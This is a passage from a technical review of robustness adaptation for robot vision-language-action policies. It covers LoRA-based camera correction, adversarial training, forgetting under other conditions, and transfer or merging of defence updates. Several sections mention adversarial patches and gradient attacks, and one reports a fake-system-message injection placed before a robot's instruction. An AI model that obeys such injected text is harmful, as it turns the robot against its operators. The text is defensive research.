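A working robot is more likely to encounter a bumped camera than a printed adversarial patch. Moved cameras, dim light, noisy sensors and reworded instructions do not change in response to the policy, so a developer can often record a few examples of the new condition and train on them. Like the patch defences, much of the work on adapting to these conditions retrains the visual side of the policy, but it often uses LoRA or an even smaller update. Such updates can recover almost all of the lost performance under the targeted condition, but they can also change success rates under conditions not covered in training, which most studies do not check.

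### Correcting the features for a moved camera

In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a new camera position mainly distorts the visual encoder's output, while the rest of the policy remains competent. They tested this on π0.5 by freezing the language backbone and action expert and training very small updates on the visual side, using one demonstration per task.

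Their smallest update, feature token modulation (FTM), leaves the encoder's weights alone and adjusts the feature vectors that come out:

$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$$

F holds one vector of 2,048 numbers for each image tile. The trained vectors γ and β are the same length, and FTM applies the same γ and β to every tile of every image. If a feature averages 4 in frames from the original camera and 2 in frames from the new one, a γ of 1 doubles it and restores the old average. The other method, feature linear adaptation (FLA), applies ordinary rank-16 LoRA to the encoder's linear layers.

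The table shows success rates in per cent on LIBERO tasks with altered images. The last row gives results for a standard LoRA setup applied to the whole policy and trained for the same number of steps as FLA.

| Update to π0.5 | Trained parameters (millions) | New camera view | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| FTM | 0.004 | 87.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
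| FLA | 4.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| LoRA setup for the whole policy | 467 | 90.3 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.5 |

Only the new camera view caused a large drop in performance, and training about 4,000 parameters recovered most of it. FTM applies the same adjustment to every image tile, so it cannot move information from one part of the image to another. Much of the drop must therefore have come from a general shift in the features, and the frozen backbone could use them once FTM had corrected that shift. The wrist camera, which stayed where it was, may have supplied the detail needed for grasping.

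The 99% saving in trained parameters is less impressive than it looks. Adapters for a policy of this size need far fewer than 467 million parameters. The official LoRA setup for π0.5 leaves the whole visual encoder trainable, and the visual module has about 412 million parameters, so most of the 467 million probably belong to a fully trained encoder. If so, rank 16 in the encoder does as well as training it fully, which is a more interesting result. Rank 32 raised success only to 91.2%.

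In contrast, adapters on π0's encoder did much worse than full training on Ferchau and colleagues' assembly bench. But π0 had to learn new tasks there, whereas here π0.5 had already learned the tasks and the viewing angle was new.

These experiments do not settle which part of the model is at fault. Li and colleagues showed that changing the visual side is enough, but they did not test whether an equally small update to only the language backbone or the action expert would also work. Their theoretical argument also has a gap, because it bounds the change in the policy's actions by the distance between the corrected features and the average feature vector under the original camera. If that distance were close to zero, every frame would produce nearly the same features and the policy could not tell where anything was. A useful bound would compare each frame with the matching frame from the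 original camera.

With trained prompt tokens added, the policy averaged 75.1% over the four conditions, worse than the 83.6% it averaged without any adaptation. On a real Franka arm, the researchers adapted π0.5 to a new viewpoint with rank-32 FLA. They report that it completed five tasks consistently but give no success rates.

### Training on many kinds of disturbance

A developer who cannot predict the next disturbance might train on many at once. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* with a method called RobustVLA, which is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of the same name. They train π0's action expert in full and its vision-language model with LoRA, and they use LoRA for OpenVLA.

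One study tested π0 against 17 disturbances to its actions, camera images, surroundings and instructions. Errors in the actions did the most harm. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the allowed range cut the success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% every attempt failed. A small error moves the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where the next action is likely to be worse.

RobustVLA adds two terms to π0's normal training loss. The output term alters the demonstrated action by up to ε in whichever direction most increases the loss, found with PGD. Let e be the current error in one component of the prediction. If the alteration barely affects the prediction itself, the squared error becomes

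$$(|e|+\varepsilon)^2=e^2+2\varepsilon|e|+\varepsilon^2$$

With RobustVLA's ε of 0.03, an error of 0.1 contributes 69% more to the loss than it would without the added term, and an error of 1 contributes 6% more. By this calculation, the term gives relatively more weight to small errors, although Guo and colleagues interpret it as an extra penalty on outliers. Giving small errors more weight may help because a robot that is slightly off at every step also drifts away from the demonstrations.

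The input term perturbs the images or the instruction and asks for the same action as before. At each step the trainer has to choose one kind of perturbation, and it picks the one with the highest value of

$$r(\omega)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N(\omega)}}$$

Here r(ω) is how much perturbation ω has recently raised the loss, in standardised units, n is the number of steps so far, N(ω) is how often the trainer has already chosen ω, and c is a constant set to 1. At step 1,000, the second part is 0.83 for a perturbation chosen 10 times and 0.13 for one chosen 400 times. The trainer therefore concentrates on the perturbations that raise the loss most but keeps returning to those it has rarely chosen. It also adds a PGD attack on the images with a limit of 8/255.

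The next table shows the published success rates for the 17 disturbances, averaged by disturbance type. "Random perturbations" means training on randomly chosen input disturbances without the rest of the method.

| Training of π0 | No disturbance | Actions (5) | Camera images (6) | Surroundings (3) | Instructions (3) | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 44.5 | 62.6 | 74.8 | 80.9 | 62.6 |
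| Random perturbations | 94.8 | 44.3 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| RobustVLA without the output term | 94.9 | 48.5 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 71.7 |
| RobustVLA without the input term | 96.0 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| RobustVLA with random choice of perturbation | 94.9 | 53.3 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
| RobustVLA | 95.5 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 76.9 | 88.5 | 76.6 |

Training with random perturbations raised success on disturbed images by about 7 points, but lowered it by a similar amount when the surroundings changed and by nearly 12 points when the instructions changed. Overall, average success was slightly lower than with ordinary training. RobustVLA raised success under all 17 disturbances, and about half of its 14-point gain came from choosing the perturbation by its measured harm.

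Most of that gain comes from disturbances included in training. The paper cites external pushes on the arm as a disturbance that was not included, and RobustVLA raised success under those pushes only from 37.1% to 40.8%. On the OpenVLA backbone, the average gain was 13.2 points.

On a real FR5 arm with 25 demonstrations per task, RobustVLA beat π0 by 65.6 points under physical disturbances such as a neon light, altered motor calibration and garbled speech input. More ordinary data narrowed the gap but did not close it. On one task, π0's success under disturbance rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60.0% with 50 and 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA's went from 92.5% to 95.0%. Each task had only ten trials for each of the four types of disturbance, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

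### Finishing on clean data

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) divide training into two stages in *STRONG-VLA*. They argue that training on disturbed and clean inputs together pulls the weights in opposite directions, because disturbed inputs teach a policy to ignore detail and clean inputs teach it to use detail. The first stage lasts 50,000 steps and introduces corrupted instructions, then corrupted images. For each type, the disturbances become more severe and frequent over three phases, shifting the mix from mostly clean demonstrations to mostly disturbed ones. The second stage trains only on clean demonstrations for 8,000 steps at a tenth of the learning rate.

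For OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, both stages train rank-32 LoRA matrices on the linear layers of the transformer blocks. The paper describes the π0 runs inconsistently, once as direct fine-tuning of the policy and once as parameter-efficient, so those results are weak evidence about LoRA.

The gains were largest for disturbed instructions and much smaller for disturbed images. When an attacker placed a fake system message before the instruction, the original OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 1.25% of attempts and the retrained one in 83.75%. The table gives success rates (%) for variants of the training on OpenVLA. "Unseen" disturbances belong to families left out of the training.

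| Training | Text, seen | Text, unseen | Images, seen | Images, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Disturbed and clean data together | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| First stage only | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| Two stages, severity not controlled | 62.6 | 51.9 | 46.1 | 64.4 |
| Two stages, severity rising (STRONG-VLA) | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

When the instruction is corrupted, separating the stages is only about 3 points better than mixing the data. The published figures suggest about 400 attempts for each kind of disturbance, so the margin of error for that difference is about 2.5 to 3 points. When the image is corrupted, separating the stages makes no clear difference, although both arrangements did better than the first stage alone.

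The second stage, clean training after hardening, raised success under corrupted text from 60.3% to 68.1%. This is surprising because clean training after hardening nearly erased the robustness of the image classifiers that Hua and colleagues tested. The low learning rate and short run probably helped here. The disturbances also differ, since PGD searches for the weaknesses that clean training reopens and random corruption does not.

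Robustness to one level of disturbance may not extend to a higher level. After STRONG-VLA training, OpenVLA succeeded in 65.0% of attempts under the milder image noise in the main STRONG-VLA tests, about as often as the original model. Under the heavy noise used by Guo and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 70 on the 255-step brightness scale, it succeeded in 1.0% of attempts, compared with 60.9% after RobustVLA training. On π0, STRONG-VLA was better than RobustVLA on altered colours (93.3% against 69.5%) but worse on heavy noise (81.3% against 93.8%). The π0 figures for RobustVLA match those in the original RobustVLA experiments to the decimal, so Xie and colleagues probably took them from there instead of rerunning the method.

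### Measuring the change under every condition

RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA target many conditions, but most adaptation in practice targets one. In *VLA-Retain*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how adapting to one condition affects performance under all the others. They used rank-32 LoRA to tune only the visual module (the visual encoder and projector) of five open policies that had already learned the LIBERO tasks. They kept the language backbone and the action-generating components frozen.

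One version of each policy trained on demonstrations from altered camera views and another on demonstrations with image noise. Training ran for 12,000 updates with 32 examples each, and each policy kept the learning rate recommended by its developers. The researchers then ran each tuned policy and its own untuned original on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus episodes, which cover the seven kinds of change described earlier. For each kind d, the effect of tuning is the difference in success rate:

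$$\Delta_d=S_d^{\text{tuned}}-S_d^{\text{base}}$$

The mean off-target change is the average of Δ over the six kinds that training did not target. Pairing the episodes matters because the policies start with very different success rates. Before tuning, for example, NORA-1.5 succeeded in 6.0% of the camera episodes and InternVLA-A1.5 in 80.8%.

In the table, the success columns are percentages and the other columns are changes in percentage points. The worst off-target change is the lowest of the six, and the overall change covers all 10,030 episodes. The last column comes from a separate run of 2,000 ordinary LIBERO episodes.

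| Policy | Target success, before | Target success, after | Mean off-target | Worst off-target | Overall | Ordinary LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuned on camera views* | | | | | | |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2 | 94.5 | +1.4 | −2.8 | +7.5 | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | 70.7 | 92.7 | −0.3 | −3.9 | +3.0 | −0.7 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8 | 83.4 | −5.2 | −12.4 | −4.2 | −0.3 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0 | 34.7 | −10.1 | −17.8 | −3.7 | −13.4 |
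| X-VLA | 19.6 | 89.0 | −4.6 | −10.7 | +7.0 | −3.8 |
| *Tuned on image noise* | | | | | | |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 72.8 | 92.6 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | 86.5 | 96.7 | −1.3 | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 93.7 | 91.8 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| NORA-1.5 | 16.0 | 61.3 | −1.0 | −4.4 | +6.2 | −2.0 |
| X-VLA | 60.9 | 93.7 | −2.2 | −4.2 | +3.2 | −1.1 |

Average performance on the conditions not targeted fell in eight of the ten cases, and the size of the target gain did not predict the change. X-VLA gained 69.4 points on camera views but lost an average of 4.6 elsewhere, while OpenVLA-OFT gained 39.3 on camera views and an average of 1.4 elsewhere. InternVLA-A1.5 was already good at both targets. Tuning it for camera views raised its score on them by 2.6 points, tuning it for image noise lowered its score there by 1.9, and both made it worse overall. Adapting a policy that already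 handles a condition can therefore be a mistake.

Success with reworded instructions also fell in nine of the ten cases, by 3.7 points on average over all ten. Success with rearranged objects fell in nine, by 2.5 points, and success with changes to the arm's starting pose fell in eight, by 3.3 points. The two image conditions also interfered with each other. After camera tuning, success under image noise fell for every policy except OpenVLA-OFT, for which it rose by 7.9 points.

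The 10,030 episodes are variations on only 40 tasks and so are not independent. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated the results 20,000 times, drawing tasks at random and keeping each task's episodes together. The 95% interval for the mean off-target change was entirely below zero in six of the ten cases and entirely above it in one, OpenVLA-OFT after camera tuning. They also repeated camera tuning with three training seeds and tested the results on 560 episodes. The mean off-target change was −4.0, −5.0 and −7.1 for X-VLA and +1.9, +3.8 and +1.2 for OpenVLA-OFT, so the contrast between the two models is not due to a single training run.

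The cause of the contrast is less clear. Policies whose visual module made up a larger share of the parameters tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of −0.70. That share ranged from 11% in OpenVLA-OFT to 41% in X-VLA. But with only five policies, a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time.

### How a visual update reaches language and layout

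A policy's action can be written as g(f(x), ℓ, s), where f is the visual module, x the camera image, ℓ the instruction, s the state of the arm, and g everything that stayed frozen. Tuning replaces f with f′, and f′ processes every image the robot sees from then on, including images from the original camera in an ordinary scene. To a first approximation, the action changes by

$$\Delta a\approx J(x,\ell,s)\,\big(f'(x)-f(x)\big)$$

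where J measures how strongly g reacts to small changes in the features. J depends on the instruction and the arm's pose as well as the image. The training loss limits Δa only for combinations in the training data, which here means altered views with the usual instructions and starting poses. A shift in the features that is harmless with "put the bowl on the plate" can matter when the instruction uses other words, because the backbone then relies on different features to find the bowl.

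A low-rank update trained for a new camera view can still change the model's output on the old view. A bowl seen from the old camera shares many features with the same bowl seen from the new one, so an update that responds to the new view will usually respond to the old one too.

Rewording instructions has less effect on a backbone that makes little use of them. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT acts mostly on the scene, and its success with reworded instructions changed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points after either kind of tuning. This may partly explain its good retention, and if so, that retention is not a strength to copy.

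RobustVLA's results fit the same explanation. Its random-perturbation baseline also became less successful with altered instructions, but the full method did not. The full method's action expert and backbone adapters could adjust to the altered features, and its training included disturbed instructions.

### Forgetting of the ordinary tasks

A general decline at the tasks does not fully explain the off-target losses. On ordinary LIBERO, shown in the last column of the table, success fell by at most 3.8 points, except for NORA-1.5 after camera tuning, which lost 13.4 points. When Xu and colleagues subtract this loss from each off-target change in success, all five camera-tuned policies and four of the five noise-tuned ones are still worse under at least one off-target condition.

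For NORA-1.5, though, general forgetting could account for most of the damage, because its average off-target loss of 10.1 points was smaller than its loss on ordinary tasks. InternVLA-A1.5, by contrast, lost 0.3 points on ordinary LIBERO and 12.4 points when the arm started from a different pose.

X-VLA falls in between, and the conclusion about it depends on the scale. Ordinary LIBERO success is close to its ceiling, where a large loss of ability lowers the percentage only a little. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, reduces some of this distortion. X-VLA's ordinary success fell from 97.5% to 93.7%, which cuts the odds from 39 to about 15, a factor of 2.6. Its odds fell by a factor of only 1.4 with reworded instructions (73.0% to 66.4% success) and 1.5 under image noise (60.9% to 50.2%). On this scale, a general loss of skill could explain X-VLA's off-target losses. It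 cannot explain InternVLA-A1.5's, where the odds fell by a factor of 1.2 on ordinary tasks and 1.7 with a changed starting pose.

The size of the loss matters more to a user than its cause, but the cause affects the choice of remedy. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations might reduce general forgetting, while fixing interference with one particular condition would require examples of that condition.

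### Wider data, smaller updates and preserved features

Xu and colleagues also trained all five policies on a mixed set covering five of the seven kinds of change, leaving out starting pose and object layout, with the same number of updates. For every policy, overall success changed more favorably than with either targeted set, ranging from −2.1 points for InternVLA-A1.5 to +13.6 for X-VLA. Every policy still lost success on at least one kind of change, and gains on camera views were smaller than with camera data alone. The fixed number of updates may explain part of this, since each kind of change received fewer examples.

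The best layers to adapt differed between policies. For X-VLA, adapting only the encoder kept the full 69.4-point gain on camera views and reduced the mean off-target loss from 4.6 to 3.9 points. Adapting only the projector gave about half of the target gain and lowered success on reworded instructions by 13.3 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, adapting both parts worked best, but the projector alone gave 33.8 points of the 39.3-point gain. So a correction applied after the encoder, like FTM on π0.5, can recover most of the loss in some policies but not in others.

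They tested two ways of limiting the damage on the same two policies. WiSE-FT interpolates between the original weights and the tuned ones, as RETAIN does, and needs no further training. Feature preservation adds a penalty during training when the projector's output moves away from that of a frozen copy of the original visual module. The penalty is modelled on an earlier method called DELTA:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}a_c\,e_c$$

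C is the number of features in each vector, and e_c is the mean squared change in feature c. The weight a_c is larger for features to which the action loss is more sensitive, so the penalty discourages changes to those features most strongly. The researchers set λ to 1 for both policies.

The table gives the change in success after camera tuning, in percentage points. The interpolated weights keep 75% of the LoRA update.

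| Condition | X-VLA, LoRA | X-VLA, interpolated | X-VLA, features preserved | OpenVLA-OFT, LoRA | OpenVLA-OFT, interpolated | OpenVLA-OFT, features preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | +69.4 | +59.8 | +62.7 | +39.3 | +36.9 | +13.6 |
| Start pose | +0.5 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +0.3 | +1.0 | −7.2 |
| Wording | −6.6 | −0.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −27.2 |
| Light | −2.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 | −23.9 |
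| Background | −3.9 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +2.0 | +3.8 | −37.8 |
| Noise | −10.7 | −3.4 | +0.8 | +7.9 | +7.5 | −25.5 |
| Layout | −4.9 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −2.8 | −0.1 | −17.2 |
| Overall | +7.0 | +9.4 | +10.9 | +7.5 | +7.9 | −16.6 |

Interpolation helped both policies. With three quarters of the update, X-VLA kept 59.8 of its 69.4 points on camera views and lost almost nothing elsewhere on average, which raised its overall gain. With half of the update, it kept only 32.0 points on camera views, so the points kept were not proportional to the share of the update kept.

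Feature preservation was the best method for X-VLA, but it left OpenVLA-OFT worse than before tuning on all six off-target conditions. Xu and colleagues do not identify the cause. The penalty is in the units of the features, which differ between policies, so the same λ can be about right for one policy and far too strong for another. OpenVLA-OFT also trained at a learning rate five times higher than X-VLA's, which could have made the combined loss unstable. A search over λ would show whether the method itself fails on OpenVLA-OFT or only this setting does.

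The penalty also keeps the features close to those with which the original policy failed, because the frozen copy processes the same altered camera image as the policy in training. The patch defences avoid this conflict by giving the frozen copy the clean frame. That is harder with a moved camera, because the bowl appears in a different tile and the two sets of features no longer correspond one to one. Computing the penalty on ordinary frames would avoid this problem. The action loss could then change the features for the new view while the penalty preserved those for the old one, but each ordinary frame would need an extra pass through the visual module.

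## Transferring and combining robustness updates

Interpolation, as in RETAIN, scales down a weight change after training. With similar arithmetic, a developer can save the change as a file, add it to a different model and subtract it again later. If this works for robustness, one laboratory could make a policy more robust, and others could add the update to their own policies without doing adversarial training themselves.

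### Arithmetic on weight changes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning a task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\lambda\tau$$

The factor λ sets the strength of the change, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it on held-out data. They made task vectors for eight image classification tasks with CLIP. Adding two of them to the pretrained model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding all eight gave up to 91.2%. With the ViT-L/14 encoder, subtracting a task's vector lowered average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, but accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Vectors for different tasks had cosine similarities close to zero, and Ilharco and colleagues suspect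 that this is why the vectors interfere so little.

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, applied the idea to robustness against ordinary image corruptions such as blur and fog. They trained one copy of a convolutional network on clean images and 19 others on one type of corruption each. From each robust copy's weight change, they removed the part that pointed in the same direction as clean training, then saved the first five layers of the remainder as that corruption's signature. On CIFAR-10, adding the matching signature to the clean network raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 65.4% to 84.8%. The clean network and all 19 signatures took up 79.9 MB, while twenty complete networks reached 89.0% but took up 1,177.6 MB.

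The signatures can also be scaled. Full or nearly full strength worked best against the most severe corruption, and 60% strength worked best against moderate corruption. But these results assume that someone picks the right signature for each image, and the experiments include no adversarial attacks.

### Why the starting weights must match

Adding an update pairs up weights by their position in the network, so both models need the same architecture. They usually also need the same starting weights, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons of a hidden layer. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, explain that the network computes the same function after the change

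$$W_1'=PW_1,\qquad W_2'=W_2P^{\top}$$

where W₁ holds the weights into the layer and W₂ the weights out of it, and any bias values move with their neurons. Suppose neuron 1 in one model responds to fine noise and neuron 2 to colour, and the two have swapped places in another model. A robustness update that weakens neuron 1 would make the first model less sensitive to noise and the second less sensitive to colour.

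Rinaldi and colleagues reorder one model's attention heads and neurons to match the other's before moving the update. This needs no data or training, but their search is approximate and may miss the best ordering. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead uses the new model's gradients to filter out the parts of an update that do not suit that model.

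Cai and colleagues found that when they trained the clean and robust networks from the same random weights, the two ended up too far apart. The signatures worked only when both started from the same trained network. Robot policies often meet this condition, because developers fine-tune many of them from one public base model. If that model's developers retrain it from scratch, old updates may no longer work on the new version.

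### Moving a patch defence to another policy

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests the idea on VLA policies. They took OpenVLA-OFT policies for LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites and hardened their visual encoders with the EDPA defence. They then tried to protect separate policies for Goal and Long, which had learned their own tasks without adversarial training. All four encoders started from the same weights.

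For each source suite i, the update is the difference between the hardened encoder and the same encoder before hardening, Δᵢ = θᵢᴿ − θᵢ. The researchers average the two updates and then restore the average to the mean length of the originals:

$$\bar\Delta=\tfrac12(\Delta_1+\Delta_2),\qquad \Delta_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\Delta_1\rVert+\lVert\Delta_2\rVert\big)}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}\,\bar\Delta$$

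The length here is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes in the encoder. The last step adds Δ_SN to the target policy's encoder. The rest of the policy stays the same, and the robot runs at the same speed.

The rescaling matters because the average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their mean length. The Spatial and Object updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.094, and their mean length was 10.60. The average of two vectors with equal length r and cosine similarity c has length r√((1 + c)/2), which here gives 10.60 × √0.547 ≈ 7.84, matching the measured value. Restoring the original length multiplies the average by 10.60/7.84 ≈ 1.35, so the result contains each source update at about 68% of full strength, compared with 50% in the plain average and 100% in the sum.

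The table shows success rates in per cent under the same fixed and adaptive two-camera patches as in the earlier test of this defence.

| Update added to the target | Goal, no patch | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, no patch | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Spatial only | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
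| Object only | 92.8 | 80.0 | – | 92.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Plain average | 94.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Rescaled average | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Sum | 86.4 | 74.2 | – | 76.8 | 54.4 | – |

A single update from another suite gives most of the protection against fixed patches. The rescaled average comes within 1 point on Goal and 6 points on Long of the same defence trained on the target suite. Under adaptive patches, the transferred defence is about 4 points behind on Goal and 3 points ahead on Long, both within or close to the sampling error. However, success on Long is only 46.6%, so the transferred defence has the same weakness as the original.

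The transfer probably works because the defence depends little on the task. Its training loss compares features with and without a patch and does not use the correct actions. The four suites also share a simulator, a robot arm and camera positions, so policies for different suites are likely to have similar weaknesses. A policy for another arm or camera would be a harder test.

It is less clear that the mean source length is the right one. Scaling the average by 1.25 gave 91.8% on Goal and 74.6% on Long under fixed patches, and scaling it by √2 ≈ 1.41 gave 93.6% and 76.2%. The differences between √2 and 1.35 are within sampling error. A developer who assumed the two updates were perpendicular and equally long would use √2 and probably do about as well. Scales near this range seem to work, but the sum is clearly too strong even without a patch.

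A cosine of 0.094 is low, but it is far above the roughly 0.00005 typical of two random vectors with hundreds of millions of entries. Suppose each update consists of a part that both share and a remainder specific to its suite, with the two remainders perpendicular. The shared part would then hold about 9% of each update's squared length. Averaging preserves the shared part but partly cancels the remainders, so the shared part would hold about 17% of the rescaled average's squared length. This would explain why the combination protects better than either source and loses less clean success, but it does not show that the shared part provides the protection.

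A direct test would combine updates from more sources. For M updates of equal length with the same cosine c between every pair, the scale that restores the length is √(M/(1 + (M − 1)c)), which is 1.35 for two updates and 2.33 for ten. Zhang and colleagues always combined two, so their results don't show whether the rule still gives a good length for ten.

They also tried keeping only the parts of the encoder where the two updates agreed best, 26 of the 51 parameter groups that training had changed. With the length restored to 10.60, success under fixed patches was 89.4% on Goal and 70.6% on Long, 6 and 9 points below the full average. Either the groups with poor agreement still contribute something useful, or concentrating the whole length in half the groups does harm.

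### Other policies and a real arm

The method also worked on OpenVLA and π0, with updates computed separately for each model. On OpenVLA, it raised success under EDPA patches from 0% to 59.2% on Goal and from 0% to 27.4% on Long. π0 was more resistant before the update, with success rates of 49.6% on Goal and 32.8% on Long, and the update raised these to 89.8% and 71.4%.

The robustness updates lowered π0's clean success on Long from 81.0% to 75.8%, and the Spatial update alone lowered it to 71.0%. On Goal, clean success fell by only 1 point. The π0 experiment may also be an easier test of transfer, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have applied the updates to the same clean checkpoint whose copies they hardened on Spatial and Object. If so, the updates never had to fit a separately trained encoder.

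The paper also tested π0 policies on a PiPER arm, using four tasks, a printed patch and 100 trials per task in each condition. For each task, the update came from two other tasks. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. The transferred defence raised success with the patch to 45.8%, compared with 48.5% for adversarial training on the task itself. An update from a single source task reached only 27.5%, a much smaller gain than in simulation, so combining sources mattered more on the real arm. The paper doesn't report the protected policies' success without a patch on the real arm, so whether the update lowers it is unknown. It also doesn't report re-optimising the printed patch against the protected policies.

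All these updates change the full encoder, with no limit on their rank. In the single-encoder version of OpenVLA, one update has about 428 million values and takes up 0.86 GB at 16 bits per value, as much as the encoder itself. Smaller updates would help a developer who wants to store several defences or send them to many robots.

### Elytra: LoRA modules as security patches

In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) train a separate LoRA module for each type of attack and add it to an already trained image classifier, much as a software vendor issues a security patch. The classifiers were two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, which they had fine-tuned to recognise 21 classes of traffic sign. The five attacks were single-step FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, and square and circular adversarial patches.

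A rank-16 adapter on only the query and value matrices of ViT-B has about 0.59 million parameters, or 0.7% of the model's 86 million. Neddo and colleagues report 99.7% fewer trainable parameters than a form of adversarial training that freezes three layers, and up to 15 times faster training. The paper is inconsistent about which layers are adapted, so the exact reduction is uncertain. The adapter's rank had little effect on accuracy.

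The table shows ViT-B's accuracy in per cent on clean and attacked images. "Separately" means the researchers trained each adapter on the original classifier alone and then combined the adapters. "In sequence" means they trained each new adapter with all the earlier ones in place and frozen.

| Adapters added | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square | Circle | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 89.8 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 94.3 | 73.7 |
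| Square only | 99.0 | 92.7 | 75.8 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| PGD only | 99.0 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Square and PGD, separately | 99.3 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| All five, separately | 59.3 | 59.2 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| All five, in sequence | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

Two separately trained adapters worked well together in most pairings. With four adapters, ViT-B's accuracy on clean images ranged from 79% to 96%, and with five the classifier performed worse than with no defence. Swin-B's accuracy on clean images fell even further, to 45.7%. Training the adapters sequentially avoided these drops on both networks, and reversing the order gave nearly the same result.

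The collapse is surprising if the combination was the weighted average that the paper describes. Each adapter would then act at a fifth of its strength, and the result should stay fairly close to the original classifier, which scored 97.7%. One possible explanation is that the researchers added the adapters at full strength. Another is that they averaged the A and B matrices separately before multiplying them, which for two adapters gives

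$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)=\tfrac14\big(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\big)$$

Averaging the two factor matrices of LoRA adapters separately, then multiplying the averages, produces cross terms that pair the output directions of one adapter with the input directions of another. These pairings were not tested in any training run. Two adapters produce 2 cross terms, and five produce 20. Averaging the adapters' products instead would avoid them.

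The robustness figures are also hard to accept. The undefended ViT-B classified 73.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the undefended CLIP encoder described earlier scored 0.0% under the same suite at half that limit. Classifying traffic signs is an easier task, but such a high score suggests that the attack did not work properly against this model.

Neddo and colleagues also computed the training attacks on the classifier without its adapters, so the attacks were never adapted to the defence. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, which allows a trainer to use the gradient at the worst-case input. But the theorem requires the worst case for the current weights, and these change as soon as the adapter starts to learn. The results show that small adapters can learn to handle particular sets of attacked images, but they are weak evidence of resistance to a new attack,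 because the paper reports no attack optimised against the finished model.

### Interference between adapters

Merging LoRA updates from different robot tasks can fail completely. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate policies on LIBERO's suites and merged them with standard methods, and every merged policy had a success rate of zero. About 75% of the entries in the merged backbone update agreed with exactly one task's own update. Using a separate mask for each task to switch off the entries that did not suit it was not enough, because the action network had been trained from scratch for each task and its last layers differed too much to average. After redesigning this network and keeping its final block separate for each task, they reached 90.2% on LIBERO.

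*Train Together or Merge Later* (2026) also identifies the action layers as a problem. Average success with four merging methods on 18 simulated tasks was 17.0% when each LoRA policy had its own layers for reading and writing actions, and 52.8% when all policies kept the base model's layers.

The transferred patch defence avoids this problem because it changes only the encoder, not the target's action layers. It also adds a single kind of change to a policy that can already perform its task, so there are no competing task skills to reconcile. The update can still interfere with the task, as the loss of clean success on π0 shows.

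A low cosine between two adapters does not guarantee that they leave each other alone. With two adapters in one layer, the output is

$$h=W_0x+B_1A_1x+B_2A_2x$$

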